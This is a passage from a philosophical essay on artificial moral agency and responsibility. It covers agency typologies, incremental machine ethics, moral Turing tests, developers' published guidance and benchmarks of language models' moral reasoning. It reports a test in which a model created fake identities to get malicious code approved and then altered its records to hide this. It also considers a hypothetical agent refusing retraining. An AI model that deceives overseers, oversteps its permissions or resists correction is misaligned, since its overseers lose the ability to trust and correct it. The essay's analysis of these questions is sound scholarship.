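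An analysis like this lets the association explain what happened, judge the arrangement and improve it, but the association still needs individual ethics to determine whom to blame. A manager who had heard a month earlier that the form was hiding dangerous faults and did nothing would be responsible. On Brey's account, the agent is no more responsible than the form. Unlike mindless morality, the account never calls the machine a moral agent, so nobody can mistake the faulty component for the culprit.

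But the table also hides a difference by putting the agent and the form in the same class. The staff can explain to the agent, but not to a form, that headaches near a boiler may mean carbon monoxide. The agent can then apply the lesson to a gas fire that nobody mentioned, or object that flagging every headache would make the urgent cases hard to spot. Brey separated drivers from speed bumps because people can argue with drivers, and by that standard the agent is somewhere between the two.

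### Eight kinds of agency

The law already treats some things as agents without asking whether they have a conscience. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, uses this to sort agency by its nature (moral or legal), its mode (individual or collective) and its bearer (human or non-human). Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting, as adults do when they sign a lease. A three-year-old has legal rights but very little legal agency. Moral agency, for Fourie, concerns an agent's intentions and inner motives. The three dimensions give eight combinations, which he grades by how widely people accept them:

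| Nature | Mode | Bearer | Example | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Individual | Human | A competent adult | Conventional |
| Legal | Individual | Human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Legal | Collective | Non-human | A company that sues another | Conventional |
| Moral | Collective | Human | A nation to blame for a war | Contested |
| Legal | Collective | Human | A nation that owes reparations | Contested |
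| Moral | Collective | Non-human | A company with moral duties | Contested |
| Legal | Individual | Non-human | An animal or AI system with legal standing | Controversial |
| Moral | Individual | Non-human | An AI system that is a moral agent | Controversial |

The typology separates two meanings of "agent", legal and moral, but either can apply to a person or a machine. An AI system in the last row would need the same kind of agency as the adult in the first. Fourie thinks probably no AI system has it, because the threshold for moral agency is so high. He has therefore judged machines by the human standard, as a comprehensive account would.

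Fourie wants to use the distinction for harms that nobody can trace to a particular human decision. He cites an August 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 researched a software project's maintainers, created several fake identities and tried to get one of them to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Fourie suggests that the law might one day recognise such a system as a legal agent, without deciding whether it is a moral one and without releasing its developers from responsibility. Companies are only a partial precedent, because a company, unlike an AI system, usually has money to pay damages. Fourie leaves open what duties an AI system could bear and what should happen when it breaks them, and until those questions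 are settled, a victim would gain nothing by suing it.

### Whether to build artificial moral agents

People can oppose building artificial moral agents without claiming that such agents are impossible. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's much-discussed *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018) argues that nobody has given a good reason to want them.

A machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role there. Machine ethicists often say otherwise, arguing that robots in hospitals and homes will need moral reasoning because they will inevitably face moral situations. But a therapy dog could hurt a frail resident of a care home, and while its trainers make sure that it is safe and reliable, nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Similarly, a program called Corti listens to emergency calls and warns the operator of signs of a heart attack. Lives may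 depend on the program, but the operator makes the decision.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would prevent harm from robots as engineers do with lawnmowers and lifts, by adding guards and sensors or limiting where people use the machines. They would call these robots "safe" rather than "moral", because the word "moral" invites users to believe that a robot cares about them. They also want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

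Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, accept that a toaster only needs to be safe, but describe three kinds of case in which safety is not enough. A robot designed only to be safe would not rescue someone who had fallen into a river. A robot triage nurse with too little medicine has to put one patient's safety before another's. A care robot that considered only safety would keep urging a patient to take pills after the patient had decided to refuse them. They think the machine has to weigh such considerations itself when no human can decide in time. They have in mind what Moor calls explicit ethical agents, which need not be conscious. A crude example would be a car that counted the pedestrians in each lane and swerved towards the smaller group, on the principle of maximising happiness.

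The car is a poor example for their side, because its designers did the moral weighing in advance and the car only has to count. A better example would be a triage robot facing a combination of needs that nobody had foreseen. The two sides also disagree about a car that won't start when the driver has been drinking, which could trap a woman trying to escape a violent partner. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think this shows how hard it is to say in advance what counts as misuse. Formosa and Ryan reply that a car that can't take her situation into account is no improvement.

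Language-model agents have strengthened that reply. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins had suggested confining unpredictable machines to harmless settings, as DeepMind's AlphaGo was confined to Go. Someone who buys an agent to handle whatever comes up cannot confine it this way, but she can still restrict its actions, for example by letting it prepare payments but not send them. Developers also now sell models that refuse some requests on ethical grounds, so a moratorium could affect products many people already use.

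Part of the disagreement is about what "artificial moral agent" means. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) points out that machine ethicists themselves aim at different grades in Moor's scheme. But most of the disagreement would remain if the term changed. If everyone said "machine that weighs moral considerations" instead, Formosa and Ryan could still want one for triage, and their opponents could still want a nurse to decide. An advantage of separate accounts is that a hospital can decide who should make a choice, and who should answer for it, without first settling whether a robot could deserve blame. Formosa and Ryan compare the owner of such a machine to a dog owner, who can be responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it.

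### A reason for the boundary

Anyone who proposes separate accounts must also justify the boundary between people and machines. The boundary cannot depend on origin, because a cloned human being would still be a person. It cannot depend on material either. If surgeons replaced a damaged part of a woman's brain with electronics and she still kept her promises and regretted her mistakes, nobody would apply the account for machines to her.

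Defenders of separate accounts have better candidates for what machines lack. Véliz appeals to sentience in *Moral zombies*. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that machines lack the experience of perceiving reasons, so a machine that behaves like a virtuous person does not act for the right reasons. Sison and Redín's distinction between making and acting depends on being alive, and Sparrow requires an expressive body and a life among other people.

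Any of these conditions could be right, but each applies to humans and machines alike. If moral agency requires sentience, a machine without it is not a moral agent, for the same reason that a human who had permanently lost all feeling would not be. A sentient machine might be one. That is a single account, which present machines do not satisfy. Sparrow allows that a machine might establish its moral reality through its expressions and its place in our daily lives, though he suspects that it would then be unclear whether it was a machine at all. Brey says that an intelligent machine could be a moral agent if it met his three conditions. People also appear in his networks as moral factors, so his account of who is responsible and his account of what contributed to the result each cover both people and machines.

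A defender of separate accounts who gives a general reason for the boundary between people and machines therefore ends up with one account of moral agency, plus useful terms for things that don't satisfy it. If she gives no general reason, the boundary is arbitrary. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* points out that a person can construct a theory that treats robots like humans without showing that there is no significant difference between them. By the same reasoning, constructing separate theories for humans and robots does not show that there is a significant difference.

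### Agents near the boundary

Brey expects some machines to be hard to classify because they could deliberate about morality, explain their decisions and take criticism, but would have no free will and could not feel praise or blame. He suggests calling them *quasi-moral agents* rather than dropping responsibility from the definition of moral agency to include them, as Floridi and Sanders did. According to *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, Beavers calls anything that does the right thing, "however determined", a moral agent, and has a separate term, "responsible moral agent".

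Neither vocabulary determines what the housing association should do when its agent makes a mistake. The association can usually both redesign the agent, as recommended in structural ethics, and give it reasons, as people do with one another. Suppose the engineers are about to change how the agent sorts requests, and the agent gives a good argument that the change would hide gas leaks. They should consider the argument on its merits, as Adam considered the unsigned note, and they can do so without deciding what the agent is. They would have to decide that only if the agent also complained that they had no right to change it.

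A three-year-old is near the boundary too. As Strawson noticed, her parents both manage her and reason with her. She can deliberate a little and take some criticism, as Brey's quasi-moral agents can, but unlike them she can already feel blame and is growing into full responsibility. Comparing the child and the machine in this way means judging both by the same conditions, which would be impossible if "agent" meant something entirely different in the two cases.

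## Muddling through without a theory

A housing association can improve the agent that sorts its repair requests without first deciding what kind of thing the agent is. Powers (2011), in *Adaptation of Programmed Constraints*, argues that machine ethics in general can work this way. He recommends that engineers adapt a machine's constraints each time it gains an ability that matters morally. In his view, people can make progress like this while they still know little about ethics or about building such systems, and without settling whether computers are intelligent or autonomous.

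### One constraint at a time

Suppose a care home buys a robot that carries meals along the corridors. At first the robot can only roll, so its only constraint is to keep clear of people. When the makers give it an arm that can open bedroom doors, they also program it to knock and wait. A year later it can process speech. Residents now say things in front of it that they wouldn't want their children to hear, so the makers program it not to repeat them. The makers have added each constraint without having to decide whether the robot is a moral agent, or whether privacy matters because of happiness, dignity or something else.

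Powers judges whether a constraint works by comparing acts. White quotes him as focusing on "the equivalence of right acts, whether they issue from a machine or a human". If a nurse acts rightly by knocking, so does the robot. Powers calls this "limited behaviorism" and does not offer it as a replacement for theories like Kant's. He starts from the fact that nobody has produced a comprehensive theory that engineers could use. He compares the builders to new parents, who learn from experience.

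Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* takes the contrary view that builders must first settle on an ethical theory or approach. In its example, you have promised to clear your elderly parents' gutters today. As you are leaving, a friend rings to say her car has broken down and reminds you that you owe her a favour. On W. D. Ross's theory, you have duties of fidelity, beneficence and gratitude. Each holds unless a stronger one outweighs it, but Ross offers only intuition for deciding which is stronger. Intuition is no use to a machine, and it gives little help to people who have no intuition about the case or have conflicting ones.

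An incrementalist can accept all of this and still start work. Anderson and colleagues, for instance, have trained programs to rank duties using cases on which ethicists agree. This requires agreement about cases, which is easier to reach than agreement about theories. But the program has nothing to learn from where ethicists disagree, and those are often the cases in which people most want help.

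### Lindblom's defence

The political scientist Lindblom (1959) recommended muddling through. In *The science of "muddling" through*, he imagines an official in charge of policy on inflation. The official could list every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and decide how much of one is worth giving up for another. He would then compare every possible policy, including the abolition of all prices and markets. Or he could muddle through by aiming to keep prices level, bearing in mind a few other goals such as full employment, and ignoring the rest for now.

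The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a page for students, compares the two methods roughly like this:

| | Comprehensive method | Muddling through |
|---|---|---|
| Values | People settle them before comparing policies | People choose values and policies together |
| Test of a good policy | It is the best means to the chosen ends | Analysts agree on it, even if they don't agree on its purpose |
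| Analysis | Covers every important factor | Leaves out some important outcomes, options and values |
| Theory | Often does much of the work | A series of comparisons largely replaces it |

Powers's proposal is much like Lindblom's, whether or not Powers had him in mind. In the care home, a daughter may want the robot to knock because her father deserves privacy. The manager wants fewer complaints, and a nurse has noticed that startled residents fall. They agree that the robot should knock, though they might never agree on why.

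Agreement is a weaker test here than in economic policy. Someone who loses her savings to inflation can complain and vote, and policymakers may take account of her next time, but a resident with advanced dementia can't complain about the robot. If the robot itself had anything at stake, nobody at the meeting would speak for it.

*Incrementalism dead yet flourishing*, a later assessment, finds that Lindblom's criticism of the comprehensive method has held up well. Evidence since 1959 has strengthened its two main foundations, the limits of individual thinking and the effect of conflicting preferences on policy. The case for muddling through as a positive method is more mixed. The same may be true in machine ethics. The lack of an agreed theory is a good reason not to wait for one, but it does not show that builders will do well without one.

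### White's objections

In response to the comparison with parents, White says that people don't expect good parents to muddle through. He accepts some improvising when a baby is unexpected, but says that people build robots deliberately. He adds that engineers design many robots to be "unfeeling killing machines", while parents don't usually raise children to be like that.

A couple can plan a child for years and still not know which child they will get. They may read parenting books, then have a deaf baby and need to learn things the books left out. Builders can also plan a machine without knowing what it will do, especially if they train it instead of writing out its behaviour.

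The comparison with raising a child is weaker in another respect, because parents know from meeting adults roughly what they are raising a child to become, but nobody has met a finished artificial moral agent. The makers of the care-home robot can tell that this year's version is more considerate than last year's, but not whether they are getting closer to building an agent or only making a machine behave more considerately. Powers would probably say that they don't need to know, which is a fair answer as long as considerate behaviour is all they want.

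White suggests in a note that early technology may limit what later builders can do. Suppose the makers save money by giving the robot no memory of individual residents, and ten years of software comes to depend on that choice. If a moral agent has to remember the people it has wronged, the makers may have to start again.

An incrementalist can answer this with the engineering advice on the University of Utah page, which is to keep future options open, decide in advance how to measure success, and set points for reviewing progress. This advice works best for reversible choices. A firm that has published a model's weights can't recall every copy, and an old man who has confided in a robot for five years can't take back what he told it.

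White also complains that every goal becomes a short-term goal, for the ethicist as well as the machine. A series of sensible steps can lead to an outcome nobody would have chosen. The robot brings meals, then talks to residents while they eat, then sits with those who can't sleep. The home needs fewer night staff after each change, and eight years later a resident may go a whole week without anyone holding her hand.

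Her family could discover this by comparing the home with how it was eight years ago, not just last year. They would have to believe that human company matters, but most people believe that without a theory. White's larger fear is that people who do without a theory for long enough will forget why they wanted one, and so arrive at Beavers's ethical nihilism. That could happen, but ordinary people have continued to have a conscience through many centuries of philosophers disagreeing about it.

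A more serious difficulty for Powers is that comparing a machine with a person in the same job takes the job for granted. Comparing a military robot's shots with a good soldier's can show whether the robot fires when a soldier should, but not whether the war is just. White is therefore right to ask where the ends come from.

### The moral Turing test

Comparing the acts of people and machines requires a way to score them, and in 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed one, the moral Turing test. According to Parthemore and Whitby, in *Artefactual ethics as opportunity for rethinking “natural” ethics*, a machine passes the test, and so counts as a moral agent, if the judges consider its decisions right in a high enough percentage of cases.

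A percentage of correct decisions doesn't show how serious the mistakes were. Suppose two care-home robots each decide correctly in 98 cases out of 100. One twice blocked a doorway, and the other twice rolled past a woman lying on the floor. To compare the robots, the judges would need some view about which mistakes matter more.

Human conduct is also an odd target for machines, because people cheat when they are short of money and snap at each other when they are tired, and nobody wants a robot that does so as often as people do. Parthemore and Whitby think it would be unfair to hold machines to a higher standard than people can meet. But they also think people excuse themselves far too easily, and should use the high standards they set for machines to raise their own.

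They deny that right acts are equivalent no matter who performs them, at least if "right" means more than having good results. On their view, an act is morally right only if its motives, means and consequences are all right. A nurse who knocks on a resident's door out of respect and a robot that knocks because it is programmed to may therefore have done different things, even if the resident hears the same sound.

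Motives, or whatever takes their place in a machine, help to predict later behavior. Kant's merchant might cheat if honesty stopped paying, and a robot rewarded in training for avoiding complaints may not knock for a resident who can't complain. Powers could reply that the care home only needs the robot to knock, but even a builder who cares only about acts has a reason to find out what produces them, since she can't test every situation in advance.

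In 2024 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave a modified moral Turing test to GPT-4, then one of the most capable language models. A representative sample of 299 American adults read moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without being told the source. They rated GPT-4's evaluations as better on almost every measure, including how virtuous and trustworthy the source seemed. When they were then asked which evaluations came from a computer, they did better than chance. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's evaluations by their quality.

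A machine can fail this test by being too good, so the test does not measure what most people want to know. This version also tested how well GPT-4 explains why something is wrong, which someone could do well without acting on it. Parthemore and Whitby define moral agency as the capacity to take responsibility, and hold that present machines lack it however well they score. They add that infants lack it too, but that most will develop it and present machines will not.

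### Acting rightly by deferring

Gudmunsen describes a system, the moral decision machine, that can respond to moral reasons but is still not a moral agent. It relies on moral deference, which means taking someone else's word for what is right. Gudmunsen holds that a responsible agent must control its actions and be aware of their relevant consequences. He concludes that the machine, like many other artificial systems that depend on deference, is not responsible for its actions.

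People also defer to others on moral questions. Suppose a man rings his sister whenever such a question comes up and always does as she says, so his conduct is as good as her advice. He returns lost wallets and visits his aunt in hospital, but when his sister tells him to read his daughter's diary, he does that too. The daughter can blame them both, since her father chose to rely on his sister and could have seen that her advice was bad. If he had been unable to question anything his sister said, most of the blame would be his sister's. Deference therefore seems to remove responsibility only when the person deferring can't judge the advice or the adviser.

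For Powers, a moral decision machine would hardly count as a failure. It does the right thing, and the people who supply its answers can be held responsible for them. This works well when those people are easy to find, as the sister is. But a language model that relies on the people who wrote its training text and rated its answers has no particular person as its source. The developer can still be held responsible for choosing the texts and the raters, but probably cannot say whose judgement the model relied on for a given piece of bad advice.

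### Which practices machines should join

In 2020, Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe made a more principled case for doing without a theory. They argued that the debate about artificial moral agency had become stuck between a standard view, on which agency requires states such as consciousness, and a functionalist view, on which it depends on what a machine can do. They thought the debate was confused and made no practical difference. They proposed that philosophers stop asking what conditions a moral agent must meet and ask instead how far people ought to include machines in practices that normally assume the participants are responsible moral agents.

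The care home could decide what the robot should do one practice at a time. Perhaps it should give evidence after a fall, since its recording may be more reliable than a tired nurse's memory. It might also be allowed to promise to wake a resident when her grandson calls, because if it always does so, she has most of what she wants from the promise. To witness a will, it would have to be able to notice whether the old man was under pressure from his nephew and answer questions about it, because a court may later need to ask.

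Gudmunsen's argument could help Behdadi and Munthe, although he uses it to defend his own condition-based account. He argues that people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing whether others are conscious, so consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency. Critics reply that people do know that other humans are conscious, so Gudmunsen restricts his argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much more uncertain.

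If he is right, people can sort agents from non-agents without first solving the problem of consciousness. But people have lived with dogs for thousands of years and with machines that hold a conversation for only a few years, so it is too early to assume that people judge these machines competently.

Behdadi and Munthe's proposal also brings back some of the old question. To judge whether a machine can join a practice without spoiling it, people have to know what the practice requires of participants. Witnessing a will requires only a few abilities. It is easier to find out whether a robot can tell that someone is frightened than whether it is a moral agent, so splitting up the question is a real gain. Blame, however, requires nearly every condition that philosophers have set for moral agency. The staff deciding whether to include the robot in that practice therefore face more or less the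 dispute that Behdadi and Munthe wanted to leave behind.

### What developers have written down

Companies that release language models have to give them guidance before philosophers agree on a moral theory. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary meanings and leaves open what, if anything, makes moral claims true. It wants Claude to spread its confidence over several moral views instead of adopting one theory, and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. Anthropic cares more about how well Claude handles actual situations than about how well it theorises.

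Anthropic's constitution for Claude limits the role of judgement with a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make biological weapons. Claude is to keep these even when it meets an argument against them that it can't refute. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it, even if Claude's own ethical judgement favours doing so.

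OpenAI relies more on who may give instructions. Its Model Spec, first published in 2024, puts OpenAI's own rules before those of the businesses that build products on its models, and the businesses' rules before the user's. The February 2025 version lets a model consider the good of humanity when it interprets these rules, but the model should not set out to benefit humanity unless someone has told it to. On contested moral questions, OpenAI generally wants the model to describe the main views fairly.

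Both companies are muddling through in Lindblom's sense, since neither derives its guidance from a single theory and both revise it. Anthropic also prioritizes being able to correct its models, which resembles the advice to keep future options open. If developers can't yet tell whether training has given a model good values, a utilitarian, a Kantian and an Aristotelian all have reason to want developers to be able to correct it.

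A Kantian will point out that an agent that defers to its maker's judgement is not governing itself, at least on the questions where it defers. A utilitarian may see no loss in that. Developers can leave this disagreement open only while they are fairly confident that the model is not the kind of being that has a claim to govern itself.

### Measuring moral competence

Researchers who test language models without a moral theory have to decide what counts as a good answer. In 2025, Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues assembled 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria, chosen by experts, for what a model's reasoning should include or avoid. This is close to Lindblom's test of agreement, because experts can agree that a model should consider a patient's wishes even if they disagree about what the doctor should do. The researchers found that a model's results in mathematics, coding and science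 did not predict how well it did on the scenarios.

Also in 2025, Daniel Kilov and colleagues compared six language models with professional philosophers and non-experts. They assessed five abilities, including picking out the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, and noticing when important information was missing. On existing ethical vignettes, the models generally did better than the non-experts. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people.

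An ordinary vignette leaves out most irrelevant details. It might describe a nurse finding a resident's will in a drawer, and then discuss only the will. At work, she would find it among a broken lamp, forty greeting cards and a dentist's bill. If a model can discuss wills well but doesn't notice the one in the drawer, its vignette score is weak evidence of how it would do her job. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the exact result may no longer hold, but the older tests still have this flaw.

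Vanessa Cheung and colleagues, also in 2025, gave moral dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more inclined than the people to recommend doing nothing. In a later experiment, most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. For example, a model might tell a woman not to report her brother if she asked whether she should report him, but tell her not to keep quiet if she asked whether she should keep quiet.

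People also excuse failures to act more readily than harmful acts. Parthemore and Whitby doubt that this is justified, since someone can deceive you as thoroughly by what she omits as by what she says. A utilitarian would agree with them, but many Kantians think killing differs importantly from letting die. So we need some moral theory to judge whether the models' preference for inaction is a fault. But the reversals are a fault on any theory, because the woman's situation was the same both times, so engineers can start fixing them now.

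### Decisions that can't wait

The care home can decide a lot without knowing what its robot is. It can have the robot knock, keep a nurse on the night shift, and test whether the robot's advice changes with the wording of a question. It can also decide who is responsible for accidents. If the robot spills hot soup on a resident, the manager who let it serve soup can apologise to the resident, and the home and the maker can agree in their contract which of them pays. The people involved can settle these kinds of responsibility among themselves because someone has agreed to take on each one.

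They need at least part of a theory if someone suggests that the robot should bear some of the blame. Blaming the robot as well as repairing it makes sense only if it could have recognized a reason to let the soup cool and acted on that reason. The manager may also argue that she deserves less blame because the robot decided for itself. The home can reject this excuse on practical grounds, because accepting it would give managers a motive to let robots decide, but the home still won't know whether the excuse is true.

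A theory also matters for deciding what people may do to a machine. Someone who postpones that decision but treats the machine as a tool in the meantime has in practice already made it. Sometimes people can make that choice less risky. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of the models it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. Storing the weights costs little, and it lets people bring a model back if they later conclude that they shouldn't have withdrawn it.

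Other cases can't be settled this way. Suppose an agent with a long memory objects to retraining, its developers find its reasons weak, and it still refuses. When a competent adult refuses a treatment, her doctors must usually respect her decision even if they think her reasons are poor, but nobody has to respect a care-home robot's refusal to leave its charger. The developers must either retrain the agent or leave it alone, and to justify their choice they would have to say whether the agent is more like the patient or the robot, and why.
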